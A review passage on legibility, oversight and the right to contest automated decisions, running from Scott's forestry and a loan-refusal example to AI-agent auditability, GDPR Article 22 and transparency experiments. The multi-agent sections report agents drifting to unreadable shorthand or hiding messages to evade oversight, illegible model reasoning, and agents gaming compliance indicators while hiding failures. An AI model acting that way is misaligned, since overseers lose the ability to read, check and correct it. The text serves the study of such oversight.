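In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested correction directly. At Yale, 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed preset paths.

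The experiment had a two-by-three design. The robot planned to succeed in either 25% or 75% of its attempts, and its motion was legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. Each participant saw only one of the six combinations. The researchers expected legible motion to help people judge when to step in, but it had no significant effect on how accurately they did so. The robot's competence did:

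| Average per person | Robot planned to succeed in 25% of attempts | Robot planned to succeed in 75% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures left uncorrected | 11.3%, or about 5 of 48 | 2.8%, or about 0.4 of 16 |
| Planned successes corrected anyway | 2.0%, or about 0.3 of 16 | 9.8%, or about 5 of 48 |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would trust a competent robot too much and an incompetent one too little. They suggest that people instead hold a competent robot to a high standard and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

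The timing of the corrections fits this. When the motion was legible, people corrected the incompetent robot when it had only about 4% of its path left, compared with 16% for the competent one. Legible motion did not make people step in earlier overall, so they may have had the information in time and waited anyway.

The design may also have limited how much legibility could help. In half of the planned failures, the robot aimed at a spot near the correct hole instead of at a hole of the wrong colour. Even the most legible motion towards that spot would have looked much like motion towards the correct hole until late in the reach.

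With only ten people in each combination, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Each person made 64 attempts, but the accuracy analysis used one rate per person, so the extra attempts did not make up for the small number of people. In the 2014 videos, legibility accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores among hundreds of recruits. A study of 60 people would usually fail to detect an effect on accuracy that small. The result is evidence against a large benefit, at least for people who already know the right answer and can wait until the last moment to act.

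## Legibility in politics and institutions: systems that overseers can read

A designer makes a robot arm legible by shaping its path so that a bystander can tell where it is going. In politics, the observers do the shaping, because officials who cannot make sense of a society rearrange it until they can. The political scientist James C. Scott described this habit in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which gave "legibility" its meaning in political theory. Scott mostly used the word as a warning, but people who write about governing AI now use it for a property that a safe system should have.

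### Scott's forest

Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), a short restatement of the book for the online magazine Cato Unbound, begins with a country road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it takes them to Guilford, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road. These names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears "I'm on the Durham Road" doesn't know where to send help, so the state's maps call the road Route 77. Each kind of name is legible to different readers. The number identifies a single road for a stranger but omits the road's destination, which is what the locals most wanted to know.

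Renaming a road does little harm. Scott's best-known case, scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, shows how the same process can go badly wrong. Officials there wanted to know how much revenue the crown's forests could yield each year. Foresters marked out sample areas, sorted the trees into five size classes, estimated the timber in a tree of each class from the geometry of a cone, and counted the trees. In modern notation, a sample with nₖ trees of class k, each holding vₖ of timber, contained

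Σₖ nₖ vₖ

A forester could use such figures, with some assumptions about growth, to draw up tables showing how much to cut each year without depleting the forest.

The tables left out anything that had no revenue value. Villagers fed leaves to their animals, made medicine from bark and roots, and used branches for fence posts and kindling, but the crown could earn little from these uses. The omissions made the description of the forest poorer but had not yet changed the forest itself.

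Then the foresters made the forest fit the description. They planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine in straight rows, all of one age, and cleared the underbrush. Crews could now work from a few simple rules, and merchants could buy uniform logs. For nearly a century the new forests gave steady yields at low cost, and the German method became the world standard. But the trees depended on soil the old forest had built up. Without fallen wood, undergrowth and the animals that lived in them, the soil did not recover, and growth declined steeply. Stands of a single species also proved vulnerable to disease and storms. Foresters ended up buying fertiliser and pesticides and trying to reintroduce the birds and insects they had driven out.

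The forest story shows how legibility can do damage, but not how often it does so. Foresters in the field were rarely as rigid as their models, and the political scientist David Laitin complained that Scott picked his cases from the whole of history and made little effort to weigh counterexamples. *Letters Department* (Levy, 2010), a reply to the same essay, adds that Scott's planners often succeed, in the sense that they learn much of what they need to administer.

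### Legible to whom, and at whose cost

People often understand well why overseers want to make them legible. In 1427 Florence tried to record the name, wealth, land and age of everyone in its territory, at a time when few Tuscans outside the great families had a surname. About a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside. The census failed, largely because people were slow to cooperate. In the United States, officials later imposed fixed surnames on indigenous peoples while issuing the property deeds that helped to take most of their land.

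People also change the things that officials observe. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury could make up its losses by raising the rate, but according to Scott's Cato Unbound essay, the damage to rural health lasted more than a century.

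A loan applicant is in much the same position. Her row of values x includes her salary but not the brother who would cover a missed payment. If she learns what the bank counts, she may take out a credit card she doesn't need, just to create a repayment record, and the bank will then learn less from such a record than it used to. Scott thought large companies simplify at least as drastically as states do, because a company's simplifications have to be profitable.

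### Principle 9 of the Singapore Consensus

The recent demand for legibility concerns AI *agents*, programs built on language models that plan a task, use tools such as search or payment systems, check the result and continue. An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees an output. In May 2026, Singapore hosted a conference on the safety of agents, which produced the Singapore Consensus, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including auditability (Principle 3) and legibility (Principle 9).

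An agent is auditable if an investigator can reconstruct what it did, and legible if people can understand what it did. Suppose an agent at the bank makes 400 tool calls while processing one application, and the bank keeps a perfect log. An auditor can establish that call 212 fetched the credit history of another woman with the applicant's name. But she may still be unable to tell from the log why the agent fetched it or whether the agent used it. Under Principle 9, the bank's supplier should present the agent's plan, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms that operators, users and affected outsiders can follow.

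The companion report makes developers responsible for building the displays, and the organisations that deploy the agents responsible for choosing which decisions are serious enough to flag. It describes a proposed format, the Minimal Explanation Packet, which would combine a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and indicators of whether the agent followed policy. It also reports that a coalition of Chinese developers has committed to alerting users to critical operations, since a record that could be looked up later is of little use to a person who cannot watch every step.

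This sense of the word is broader than Scott's and overlaps with explainability. The companion report lists the AI Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions as part of the legal background to Principle 9. Scott's readers were also more powerful than the people they read, whereas Principle 9 is meant to help people read machines and, through them, the companies that run them. This shift in power explains how legibility, which Scott warned about, could come to be seen as a virtue. The shift is incomplete, though, because the log of those 400 calls contains the applicant's payslips, so anyone who reads it to check the agent also sees her private information.

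### Records without readers

Keeping records that outsiders can read is harder than just keeping records. The Inca recorded information on khipus, sets of knotted cords, and many of the cords outlasted the people who knew how to read them. Tallam (2026) argues in *The Khipu Problem* that the logs of AI systems can become unreadable in the same way. An institution may keep every prompt, tool call and approval but no longer be able to tell which of them made up a particular decision.

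Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, calls keeping the logs *trace retention* and keeping them readable *interpretive continuity*. The unit to be read is an episode, a stretch of activity by several programs and people that ends in one consequential outcome:

e = ⟨i, q, a, b, s, ρ, o, T⟩

For the loan, i identifies the episode, q is whoever made the request, a is the chain of authority under which the system acted, and b is the set of boundaries in force, such as which databases it could open. The remaining items are the evidence in scope (s), the software that actually ran (ρ), the refusal (o) and the set of surviving traces (T). A reader has interpretive continuity if she can recover the other seven items from T without depending on anyone's memory, so a bank doesn't provide it if its records make sense only while a particular engineer still works there.

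Tallam wants the item s to separate the evidence the system used from evidence it could have used but didn't, and from evidence it had no permission to see. If the applicant's bonus appeared on a payslip in a folder the system could not open, a list of the documents it consulted would look complete and would not show that the payslip was missing.

Tallam also separates three situations that a reviewer might lump together as uncertainty. The loan examples here are invented.

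| Problem | What the reviewer of the loan finds | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The result of the credit search has disappeared | Recover it, or place less confidence in the decision |
| Ambiguous evidence | An officer opened the file, but it is unclear whether she changed anything | Review the case, escalate it or record the disagreement |
| Structurally unreadable evidence | All the logs survive, but nothing ties any search to this application or to anyone's authority | Block or restrict the action, and stop treating the refusal as settled |

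In the last case, more storage would not help, because the reviewer doesn't know what kind of fact would answer her question. Tallam concludes that systems should not carry out certain consequential actions unless they leave a record that future outsiders, including courts, regulators and affected people, could read. The argument is conceptual. Tallam has not tested whether reviewers given such records reach better decisions, or measured how much the records would cost.

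### Faults between the outputs

Such records are worth having even if every agent can explain itself, because harm can emerge when many individually reasonable actions combine, with no decisive step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, calls this *diffuse causation*.

Suppose the bank has replaced its single model with four agents. The first searches credit records and accurately reports a "possible match" with a defaulter. The second condenses the file to one page and writes "default on record", which is a fair abbreviation if the match is right. The third feeds the page to the scoring model, which returns 0.74. The fourth compares this score with the threshold of 0.80 and drafts a refusal.

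A supervisor could ask for an explanation of any of these outputs and get a faithful one. The scoring model did lower the score because of the default, and the lender could send the applicant a truthful counterfactual letter saying that she would have got the loan without it. Neither explanation would show that the word "possible" disappeared between the first agent and the second, because that is visible only in a record that joins the outputs into one case.

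The same record could support repair. With 10,000 refusals stored in a common form, the supervisor could count how often a qualified match became an unqualified default, and in whose files. She could not do that with 10,000 letters, each explaining a score. Scott described this kind of reading, but here the official uses it to protect the people in the files.

Reid and colleagues warn that the difficulty grows when agents belong to different organisations. If an outside agency runs the credit search, the bank's log and the agency's log each cover only part of the case, so neither firm can assemble the whole case alone.

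### Conventions that people cannot read

The agents have written in English so far, but they may not continue to. Reid and colleagues use the term *legibility collapse* for a process in which repeated interaction leads agents to drift from ordinary language towards shorter or more specialised formats that people can't interpret without special tools. This can happen without anyone intending it. A shorthand that saves time spreads as newer agents adopt it because others already use it, and on the open internet no authority is responsible for keeping the traffic readable. Audits may continue for some time before anyone notices that they no longer work. Agents might also hide messages in ordinary-looking text to avoid oversight, which Reid and colleagues treat as a separate danger.

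They say that nobody has yet observed agents reshaping their surroundings at scale, so the case rests on smaller pieces of evidence. In experiments, populations of language models have settled on shared conventions without a central organiser. In AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work together, the agents wrote machine-readable files to introduce themselves to other agents and revised their conventions after misunderstandings. Agents also write a growing share of the tools that other agents use. In one collection of such tools, the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. This evidence shows that agents make conventions, but not that they make ones humans can't read.

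The closest evidence of lost readability comes from a single model, Claude Fable 5. Reid and colleagues point to Anthropic's documentation, which discusses the model's tendency to produce illegible reasoning after training for performance. If such training can make the notes a model writes for itself harder to read, similar pressure could plausibly affect the notes that models write for each other.

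Like the name "Durham Road", the shorthand works well for people who use it every day but is useless to a stranger who arrives after an accident. Reid and colleagues suggest a version of Route 77, in which agents use whatever format they like but must add a justification in a fixed form that an overseer can read. They concede that the justification may not match the actual reasoning. They also leave open whether every action needs to be readable, or whether tools that translate the agents' messages when needed would be enough.

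Requiring agents to write readable messages may make them slower or less capable, and a firm that accepts this could lose business to one that doesn't. In the villages Scott describes, standardisation also destroyed knowledge that people relied on. Replacing an agent's shorthand with English seems a much smaller loss, at least while the shorthand's only value is speed.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Gradual Disempowerment* why the loss of readability could matter beyond any one bank. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably well off. If AI takes over most of the work, the second reason weakens and more depends on deliberate steering. That requires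 people to understand the systems they steer, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy run by AI might become too complex for people to make informed decisions about it or regulate it effectively. They also doubt that close oversight of AI labour could keep pace with its speed and scale, so readable records would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

### What the summary leaves out

Nobody will read 400 tool calls for each of 10,000 refusals, so the supervisor will read summaries, which bring back Scott's problem. Whoever designs the summary chooses a few fields, much as the foresters chose five size classes, and the supervisor won't see anything that has no field. If the standard record has a yes-or-no field for default, the word "possible" is lost again, this time from the supervisor's own database, and nothing in the table would show her that it was missing.

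*Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) applies Scott's point to modern data systems. A music service can register which songs a listener skips, but not whether she is working or having friends round. Hospitals want to promote health, but their systems can register only measures such as length of stay and readmission rates. Kommers and colleagues think language models offer a solution. Institutions used numbers because no staff could read a long description of every case. A language model can, so an institution could keep the descriptions and still handle many cases. In the loan example, the file could say that the applicant is a carpenter who earns little in winter and has always caught up by May.

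That would have helped the people whose irregular incomes the model underrates. But a model that condenses 10,000 such descriptions for a supervisor still has to leave out most of their detail, and its choices about what to keep are harder to inspect than a list of boxes. Kommers and colleagues list preserving context as an unsolved challenge. There is also a privacy drawback, which some of the people who were slow to comply in Florence would have recognized: a bank that knows about her winters knows much more about her than one that knows only her salary.

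A better reply accepts that oversight always simplifies. Scott agrees that a state needs some legibility for any intervention, whether it is paying disability benefits or watching its enemies. In *Perhaps Sometimes* (Cato Unbound, 2010), the economist Brad DeLong gives an example from the late Roman Empire. The emperor Justinian could not see what was happening in the countryside, where landlords had turned his soldiers into their own strongmen and used them to beat tenants. Being illegible to the emperor left the tenants under the landlords' power rather than free. Applicants to a bank are in a similar position when its supervisor cannot understand how it works.

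Overseers can still ask for simplifications that preserve the original. Once the foresters had replaced the forest with spruce, the villagers could not gather bark from it. But the bank can keep the full log when it summarizes an agent's work. If the summary also lists what it omits, as Tallam's treatment of unused and inaccessible evidence would require, a suspicious supervisor can check the log. Storage and privacy limit this approach, but it removes much of the danger of describing a system in too little detail.

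It does less to stop people from rebuilding the system to suit the description. A bank that rewards suppliers for clean compliance indicators will tend to get agents that produce clean indicators, just as France's window tax led to houses without windows. Such an agent's full log may also look clean, and AI that handles complaints before they reach anyone outside could hide the remaining failures from the public. The supervisor therefore needs some evidence that the agents did not produce, such as the applicants' own documents or the repayment records of similar borrowers at other banks. The Singapore companion report describes one partial measure, an IBM design in which separate agents watch the main one so that people need not rely on the main agent's own account.

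In DeLong's example, Flavius Apion was one of the landlords whose men beat their tenants, and he also headed Justinian's bureaucracy. Better records of the countryside would have gone first to him. A supervisor who depends on returns that the bank designs, fills in and summarises has a similar problem. A tenant or an applicant who knows what really happened may have no way to report it to anyone else.

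## Contestability: the case for a right to challenge

A loan applicant who knows that the default on her file is someone else's needs a person who will hear her case and can change the decision. A bank could provide this even if nobody there understands its model. Some writers would therefore put a way to challenge decisions in place first, however much the bank can disclose or explain.

### Challenging a decision nobody can explain

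Walmsley argues that a person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing how the system reached it. Many grounds for complaint lie outside the model. To prove that she never defaulted, a loan applicant needs a court record, and the model's weights would not help her. The bank can then correct her file and run the model again without either of them needing to know how it works.

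Walmsley tentatively offers contestability as a substitute where nobody can make a system's inner workings understandable. He describes three ways to provide it. In the first, a person makes the decision and treats the system's output as one piece of evidence. For example, a judge would weigh a COMPAS score alongside the defendant's own arguments and would be responsible for the sentence. Walmsley accepts that this is slower and that the judge may have biases too.

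In the second, developers ask people during design and testing whether the system seems accurate and fair. In the third, the system learns from challenges, much as Spotify's recommendations improve when a listener dislikes a song. Walmsley acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a listener and Spotify both want better recommendations, while a defendant and the state want different things. He therefore suggests other signals, such as how often parole boards override a score, or whether borrowers repay when the model predicted they would not. Banks would rarely get the repayment signal, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

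Only human review gives our applicant a way to overturn the refusal of her loan. The other two methods might improve the model, but only for later applicants.

### The due-process case

Due process requires an authority to treat people fairly when it makes decisions that seriously affect them, usually by giving them notice and a hearing. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) use this principle to argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States. American proposals had concentrated on measures that cover a whole AI system, often before anyone uses it. Kaminski and Urban would keep those measures and add the individual right.

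Audits and a right to challenge are both worth having. An audit might show that a bank's model is correct for 95% of applicants, but it cannot show which of the refused applicants are among the other 5%. Some of the refused applicants know a fact that would settle whether their refusal was a mistake, and the bank will not learn it unless it asks them.

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that the US Constitution's Due Process Clause already requires contestability for many kinds of government decision, and that the Supreme Court insists on notice people can understand. The clause doesn't bind a private bank, so the case for a right to challenge its decisions has to rest on the values behind due process.

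*From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) describes two reasons for a fair procedure. The *instrumental* reason is that it tends to produce better decisions. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) extend this to the whole system, since individual challenges can reveal systemic errors. The *dignitarian* reason is that people deserve a say in what happens to them. Williams and colleagues quote the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe: "to be a person, rather than a thing, is at least to be consulted". On that view, the bank should hear the applicant even if nothing she says could get her the loan.

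Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds a psychological reason for a right to challenge. Tom Tyler found that people are more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if the authority listened to them, seemed neutral, treated them with respect and gave reasons they could follow. But a bank could also calm applicants with courteous hearings that never change its decisions. Abiri warns that such appeals teach the public to see the process as a performance.

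The main objection is that review may make decisions less accurate. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a large body of research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, shows that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. If a loan officer could overrule the model whenever an applicant seemed reliable, the bank might well approve more people who interview well and end up with worse borrowers.

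But reviewers can also correct mistakes without substituting their own judgment for the model's score. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank used an old record or miscalculated the ratio, a reviewer can enter the right figure and rerun the application. The research on human error gives the bank a reason to limit when officers may overrule a score, but that reason doesn't apply to correcting a wrong figure in Aisha's file.

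### What a working challenge needs

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes a model procedure by Lyons and colleagues. The institution tells the person about the decision and her right to contest it, explains the decision, and gives her a way to start a review. It must also settle in advance what people can contest, who may do so, who is accountable and what kind of review applies. Abiri adds conditions that stop the review from being a formality. The reviewer must be impartial, have guaranteed access to the record and be able to provide a real remedy. The deadlines must be public, and silence from the institution must not count as a refusal.

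Together these give six elements, most of which need little or no information about the model.

| Element | In the loan case | Information about the model it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The bank tells her that it used a model to refuse her, and how to challenge the refusal | Only that the bank used one |
| Access to the record | She sees the values in her file | None to check the values, some to object to how the model uses them |
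| A chance to submit evidence | She sends payslips or a court record | None to correct a fact, though a list of the fields that matter would help her choose what to send |
| An independent reviewer | Someone who took no part in the refusal hears her case | None to be independent, but perhaps a good deal to judge a complaint about the model |
| A time limit | The bank must answer within, say, 30 days | None |
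| Power to change the result | The reviewer can grant the loan | None for reversal, a great deal for repair |

How much a loan applicant needs to know to challenge a decision depends on her complaint. If she says that the default on her record isn't hers, or that she has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, she needs only her own documents. If she objects to the bank counting her postcode, she first has to find out whether it does. If she thinks the model underrates carpenters, who earn little in winter, she needs to know how other carpenters scored and whether they repaid, which she can't learn from her own file.

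It also matters who chooses the information. Williams and colleagues distinguish information that an institution pushes out from information that a challenger pulls from it. An explanation is at least partly pushed, so the bank can leave out whatever would embarrass it. Williams and colleagues prefer *reviewability*, which lets people who want to check a decision get the information they need.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a similar point about a loan applicant who understands the bank's reasons for refusing her but cannot test them. Stewart would let the applicant submit altered versions of her file to see whether the result changes. She could then test, without seeing the model's internals, whether her postcode affected the decision.

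Stewart lists five ways a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, or reasons she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it, or reach a reviewer who follows no clear standard. Or she may win and find that nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on the record. Rules that require explanations address only the first problem.

To see how much evidence matters, Stewart examined 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged algorithmic decisions. Of the 120 that had ended, the challengers' success varied greatly with what they had been able to find out:

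| Access to evidence | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| Partial: outputs or general patterns, but not the inputs or the logic | 56 | 2 |
| Full | 45 | 6 |

The middle row supports Walmsley, since nearly all these challengers succeeded without a full view of the system. In 2023, for example, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup. The agency had compared results across applicants and shown that the company's hiring software filtered out older people. All six challenges that failed despite full access were against online platforms. US law shields platforms from many claims about what their users post, so the courts could not hold these defendants liable even with full evidence.

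These figures do not show how much access improves a person's chances. Lawyers tend to bring cases they expect to win, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still going on. Stewart coded every case alone and, in borderline cases, recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, so some cases may have counted as having access because they were strong.

### Information to challenge with, or a system open to dispute

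Huang and Grote's narrow definition requires only that the applicant get information that can support a demand to revoke the decision. They use "revoke" loosely, to include review, correction or a rerun. The information need not explain anything. For example, if the bank disclosed that its model's prediction about the applicant was very uncertain, she could use that in her challenge without learning why.

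They reach this definition by separating three purposes that people have in mind when they ask for explanations.

| Purpose | Question about the loan | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the bank be using this model at all? | Nothing about any one refusal |
| Recourse | What could she change to get a loan in future? | The refusal was sound and the advice is honest |
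| Contestability | Was this refusal wrong? | The refusal may be wrong, and the bank may not want her to find out |

Justification, in their sense, concerns everyone the model might affect. It covers whether the model is reliable, which experts establish from its track record, and whether it is fair and predicts the right thing. A hospital model may predict patients' costs accurately and still be a poor guide to who needs care. Ordinary applicants can't check these things themselves, but they are entitled to know that competent people have.

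Recourse helps people plan their lives, but its usefulness depends on cooperation between the applicant and the bank. The bank can also use its advice to steer people towards choices that suit the bank. Contesting a refusal is adversarial because the bank might lose trust or face a lawsuit if the applicant finds an error, so it has a reason to hide the information she needs. Even a bank with a well-justified model and honest recourse advice could have refused her by mistake.

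Huang and Grote also ask how good her information has to be. It meets the *triggering standard* if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review, and the *overturn standard* if it is enough to reverse the decision. They define contestability by the triggering standard.

Suppose the applicant shows that a woman with her name and date of birth lives in the same city. That should trigger a review, but it doesn't prove whose default it was. The bank then traces the default to the other woman, removes it from the applicant's file and recalculates her score. If the new score is 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80, the refusal is reversed. If it is 0.78, the file was wrong but her score is still too low, so she needs another ground for reversal. The lower standard for review lets her start with a well-founded suspicion and leave the rest to a reviewer who has access to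 the model. If she had to meet the higher standard from the start, she would have to investigate the bank from outside before anyone there had to look.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues take a much broader view in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, where contestable systems are open and responsive to disputes throughout their life cycle. People could object before the system makes any decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* cites Marco Almada's proposal that people should be able to challenge the hypotheses and design choices at each stage. Before launch, a carpenters' association could point out that nearly all the bank's past borrowers had salaries, and the bank could gather better data before it refused anyone. That would also help carpenters who would never have complained.

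Huang and Grote object that the broad view of contestability includes much of what they call justification. They separate the two because showing that a model is fit for use takes different information from showing that one refusal was wrong. This is a sensible reason, and the separation also makes their definition easier to test. A researcher can give people an explanation and see whether they spot an error, but it would be hard to say what result would show that a system was open to dispute throughout its life, as the broad view requires.

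The narrow definition leaves out procedure. A bank could meet it by sending the applicant a complete and accurate file and showing her the error, even if it then ignored her letters. A bank that told her nothing but let an independent officer rehear her application would not meet it, even though she might get the loan. The last three of Stewart's five failures would not count as failures of contestability. Huang and Grote know that information needs support, so they call it only "a basis" for a demand and mention legal safeguards as a background condition. They also recommend giving people caseworkers. But a reviewer and a deadline are as basic to an applicant's challenge as information is, and a definition of contestability should include them.

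### Article 22(3) and the SCHUFA ruling

In European law, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, obtain human intervention and express their point of view. These rights apply when a contract or the person's consent permits the decision. If a separate law permits it instead, that law must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22(3) falls well short of the six elements. It gives the applicant access to a person and a chance to be heard, but it doesn't require that person to be independent of whoever built or ran the system. It also doesn't say what evidence is enough or when the refusal has to change. The GDPR's general rules do require the bank to tell her within a month what it has done about her request, though it can extend that deadline by two months if necessary.

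Kaminski and Urban distinguish *contestation rules*, which set out the procedure in advance, including notice and deadlines, from *contestation standards*, which establish a right to contest but leave the details to later decision-makers. Article 22(3) is close to a pure standard. The US law on credit card billing errors is much more like a rule. A cardholder has 60 days to send a written complaint, and the card company must acknowledge it within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. They also distinguish procedures that come with specific grounds for a challenge from procedures that do not. The billing law lists what counts as an error, so a cardholder knows what she has to show, whereas an applicant who contests a credit score under Article 22(3) has no such list.

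A rule is easier to use and enforce, but it can miss complaints its drafters did not foresee. A standard can cover new kinds of decision, but much depends on the bank's goodwill until courts or regulators specify what the standard requires.

It was also unclear whom the applicant could challenge. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a person called OQ in the court papers, and the lender refused OQ a loan. SCHUFA told OQ the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

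The Court of Justice rejected this defence in December 2023, in its ruling that a score counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score, because it had taken no decision, even though it knew how the score had arisen. The lender had taken the decision but usually could not explain the score.

The ruling lets an applicant contest a credit score with SCHUFA, which knows how the score was produced and can correct it but cannot grant the loan. If an officer at the bank signed the refusal, the bank may argue that its decision was not fully automated and that Article 22 gives the applicant no claim against it. She could then win her challenge at SCHUFA and still have to persuade the bank to reconsider her application.

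### Making the decision-maker argue its case

All these schemes leave the applicant to find something wrong. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer, two computer scientists who have applied their approach to credit decisions, would make the decision-maker show that the decision was right. In their terms, an explanation helps someone understand a decision, while a justification tries to convince her that it was a good one. A justification must therefore refer to a norm, an independent statement of what counts as a good decision, and give evidence that the decision meets it. (Huang and Grote use "justification" for the case for deploying a whole model, whereas Henin and Le Métayer apply it to individual results.)

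A lender might tell a rejected applicant who earns $40,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of $45,000. This explains the refusal, but it doesn't show that her income was a good reason for it. Telling her that she scored 0.74 and the threshold was 0.80 wouldn't help either, because she disputes the score.

Suppose instead that the bank's norm is to lend when at least 80% of comparable borrowers repay. It would have to justify the refusal with the repayment records of people with files like hers. If 74 out of 100 had repaid, the refusal would meet the norm. If 85 had, she would have grounds for reversal, even if no one had explained the model. She could also dispute the comparison, for example by arguing that the bank should have compared her with other carpenters.

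This approach moves much of the work to the party that has the records. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* likewise says that the operator should have to prove its decision was fair and complied with the relevant norms, rather than the person contesting it having to prove the opposite. The approach also gives the reviewer a question to answer, which Article 22(3) does not.

The evidence may still be poor, because the bank has repayment records only for people it accepted. If it has always refused carpenters, it has almost nobody to compare her with. In an ordinary challenge this lack of records would put her at a disadvantage, but this approach would shift that disadvantage to the bank.

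The value of a right to challenge also depends on who writes the norms. A bank that could choose its own might adopt one so loose that any refusal would meet it. Abiri argues that the rules for consequential AI systems should come from bodies whose authority the public already recognises, such as legislatures and regulators. The applicant could then challenge a refusal under a standard the bank had not written.

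## Does disclosure lead to understanding?

A refused applicant can use a right to challenge only if she, or someone acting for her, notices that something may have gone wrong. According to the argument that joins the five terms, disclosure would help with this because if the bank published its model's weights, people could study them, understand the model and see where it had failed. Researchers have tested versions of this idea, and New York City has written one into law.

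### Seeing and knowing

In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the best-known case against expecting disclosure to lead to understanding. They observe that people sometimes treat being able to see a system as equivalent to knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limits to this ideal of transparency.

Some of the limits concern missing information. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises one, that transparency assumes a system will stay the same while people examine it. If the bank retrains its model every month, the weights it published in January do not describe the model that refused her in March. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023), which draws on the same critique, adds that institutions can use disclosure to hide things on purpose. Fuller and more frequent disclosure would help with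 both problems.

Readers' own limits can also prevent understanding, and more disclosure may make this problem worse. The applicant might see every weight without knowing how they work together, or gain false confidence about a system too complex for anyone to understand. *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems* (2020) notes that readers may lack the resources or technical literacy to use what they receive, and that disclosure can confuse them.

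Abiri calls the two problems proprietary opacity and complexity opacity. A court can order a firm to disclose its formula, but the applicant may still not understand it. Jenna Burrell's classification, which *SoK* (2023) cites in a survey of transparency technologies, separates readers' lack of technical training from the scale of some algorithms, which even trained readers can't follow. An expert can help an applicant who lacks training, but may cope with the scale no better than the applicant does.

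### The apartment experiments

The standard experimental evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood.

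The model was a simple sum. Its two-feature version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting figure. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Some had the two-feature version and others had one with eight features. Another group had no model. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups with a model differed only in how it looked to them.

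For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, so disclosure gave them some understanding. But people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind those who saw no weights.

The last apartment, chosen to test whether people would catch a bad prediction, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced it far too high because the bathrooms alone added $1.05 million. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't, even though the weights showed its cause. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups stayed about equally close to the model's prediction.

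The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and showing them the weights no longer affected how well they corrected its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some of the 800 participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they hadn't been warned, but the difference essentially disappeared among those who had.

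The important result for the joining argument is that people who could predict the apartment model very well were no better at catching its mistakes. The applicant needs to understand the refusal well enough to see whether anything went wrong. She does have one advantage over the participants, who didn't know the apartments. She knows her own finances, so she would recognise a default that isn't hers without any warning message.

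### When showing the workings helps

Later studies suggest that much depends on what people are shown. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied models that first detect a few plain concepts and then predict from those alone. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. The participants with AI support used a model that was right about eight of the ten emails each person saw. Some saw only the model's verdict, while others also saw which of six cues it had detected, such as time pressure or a request to reply.

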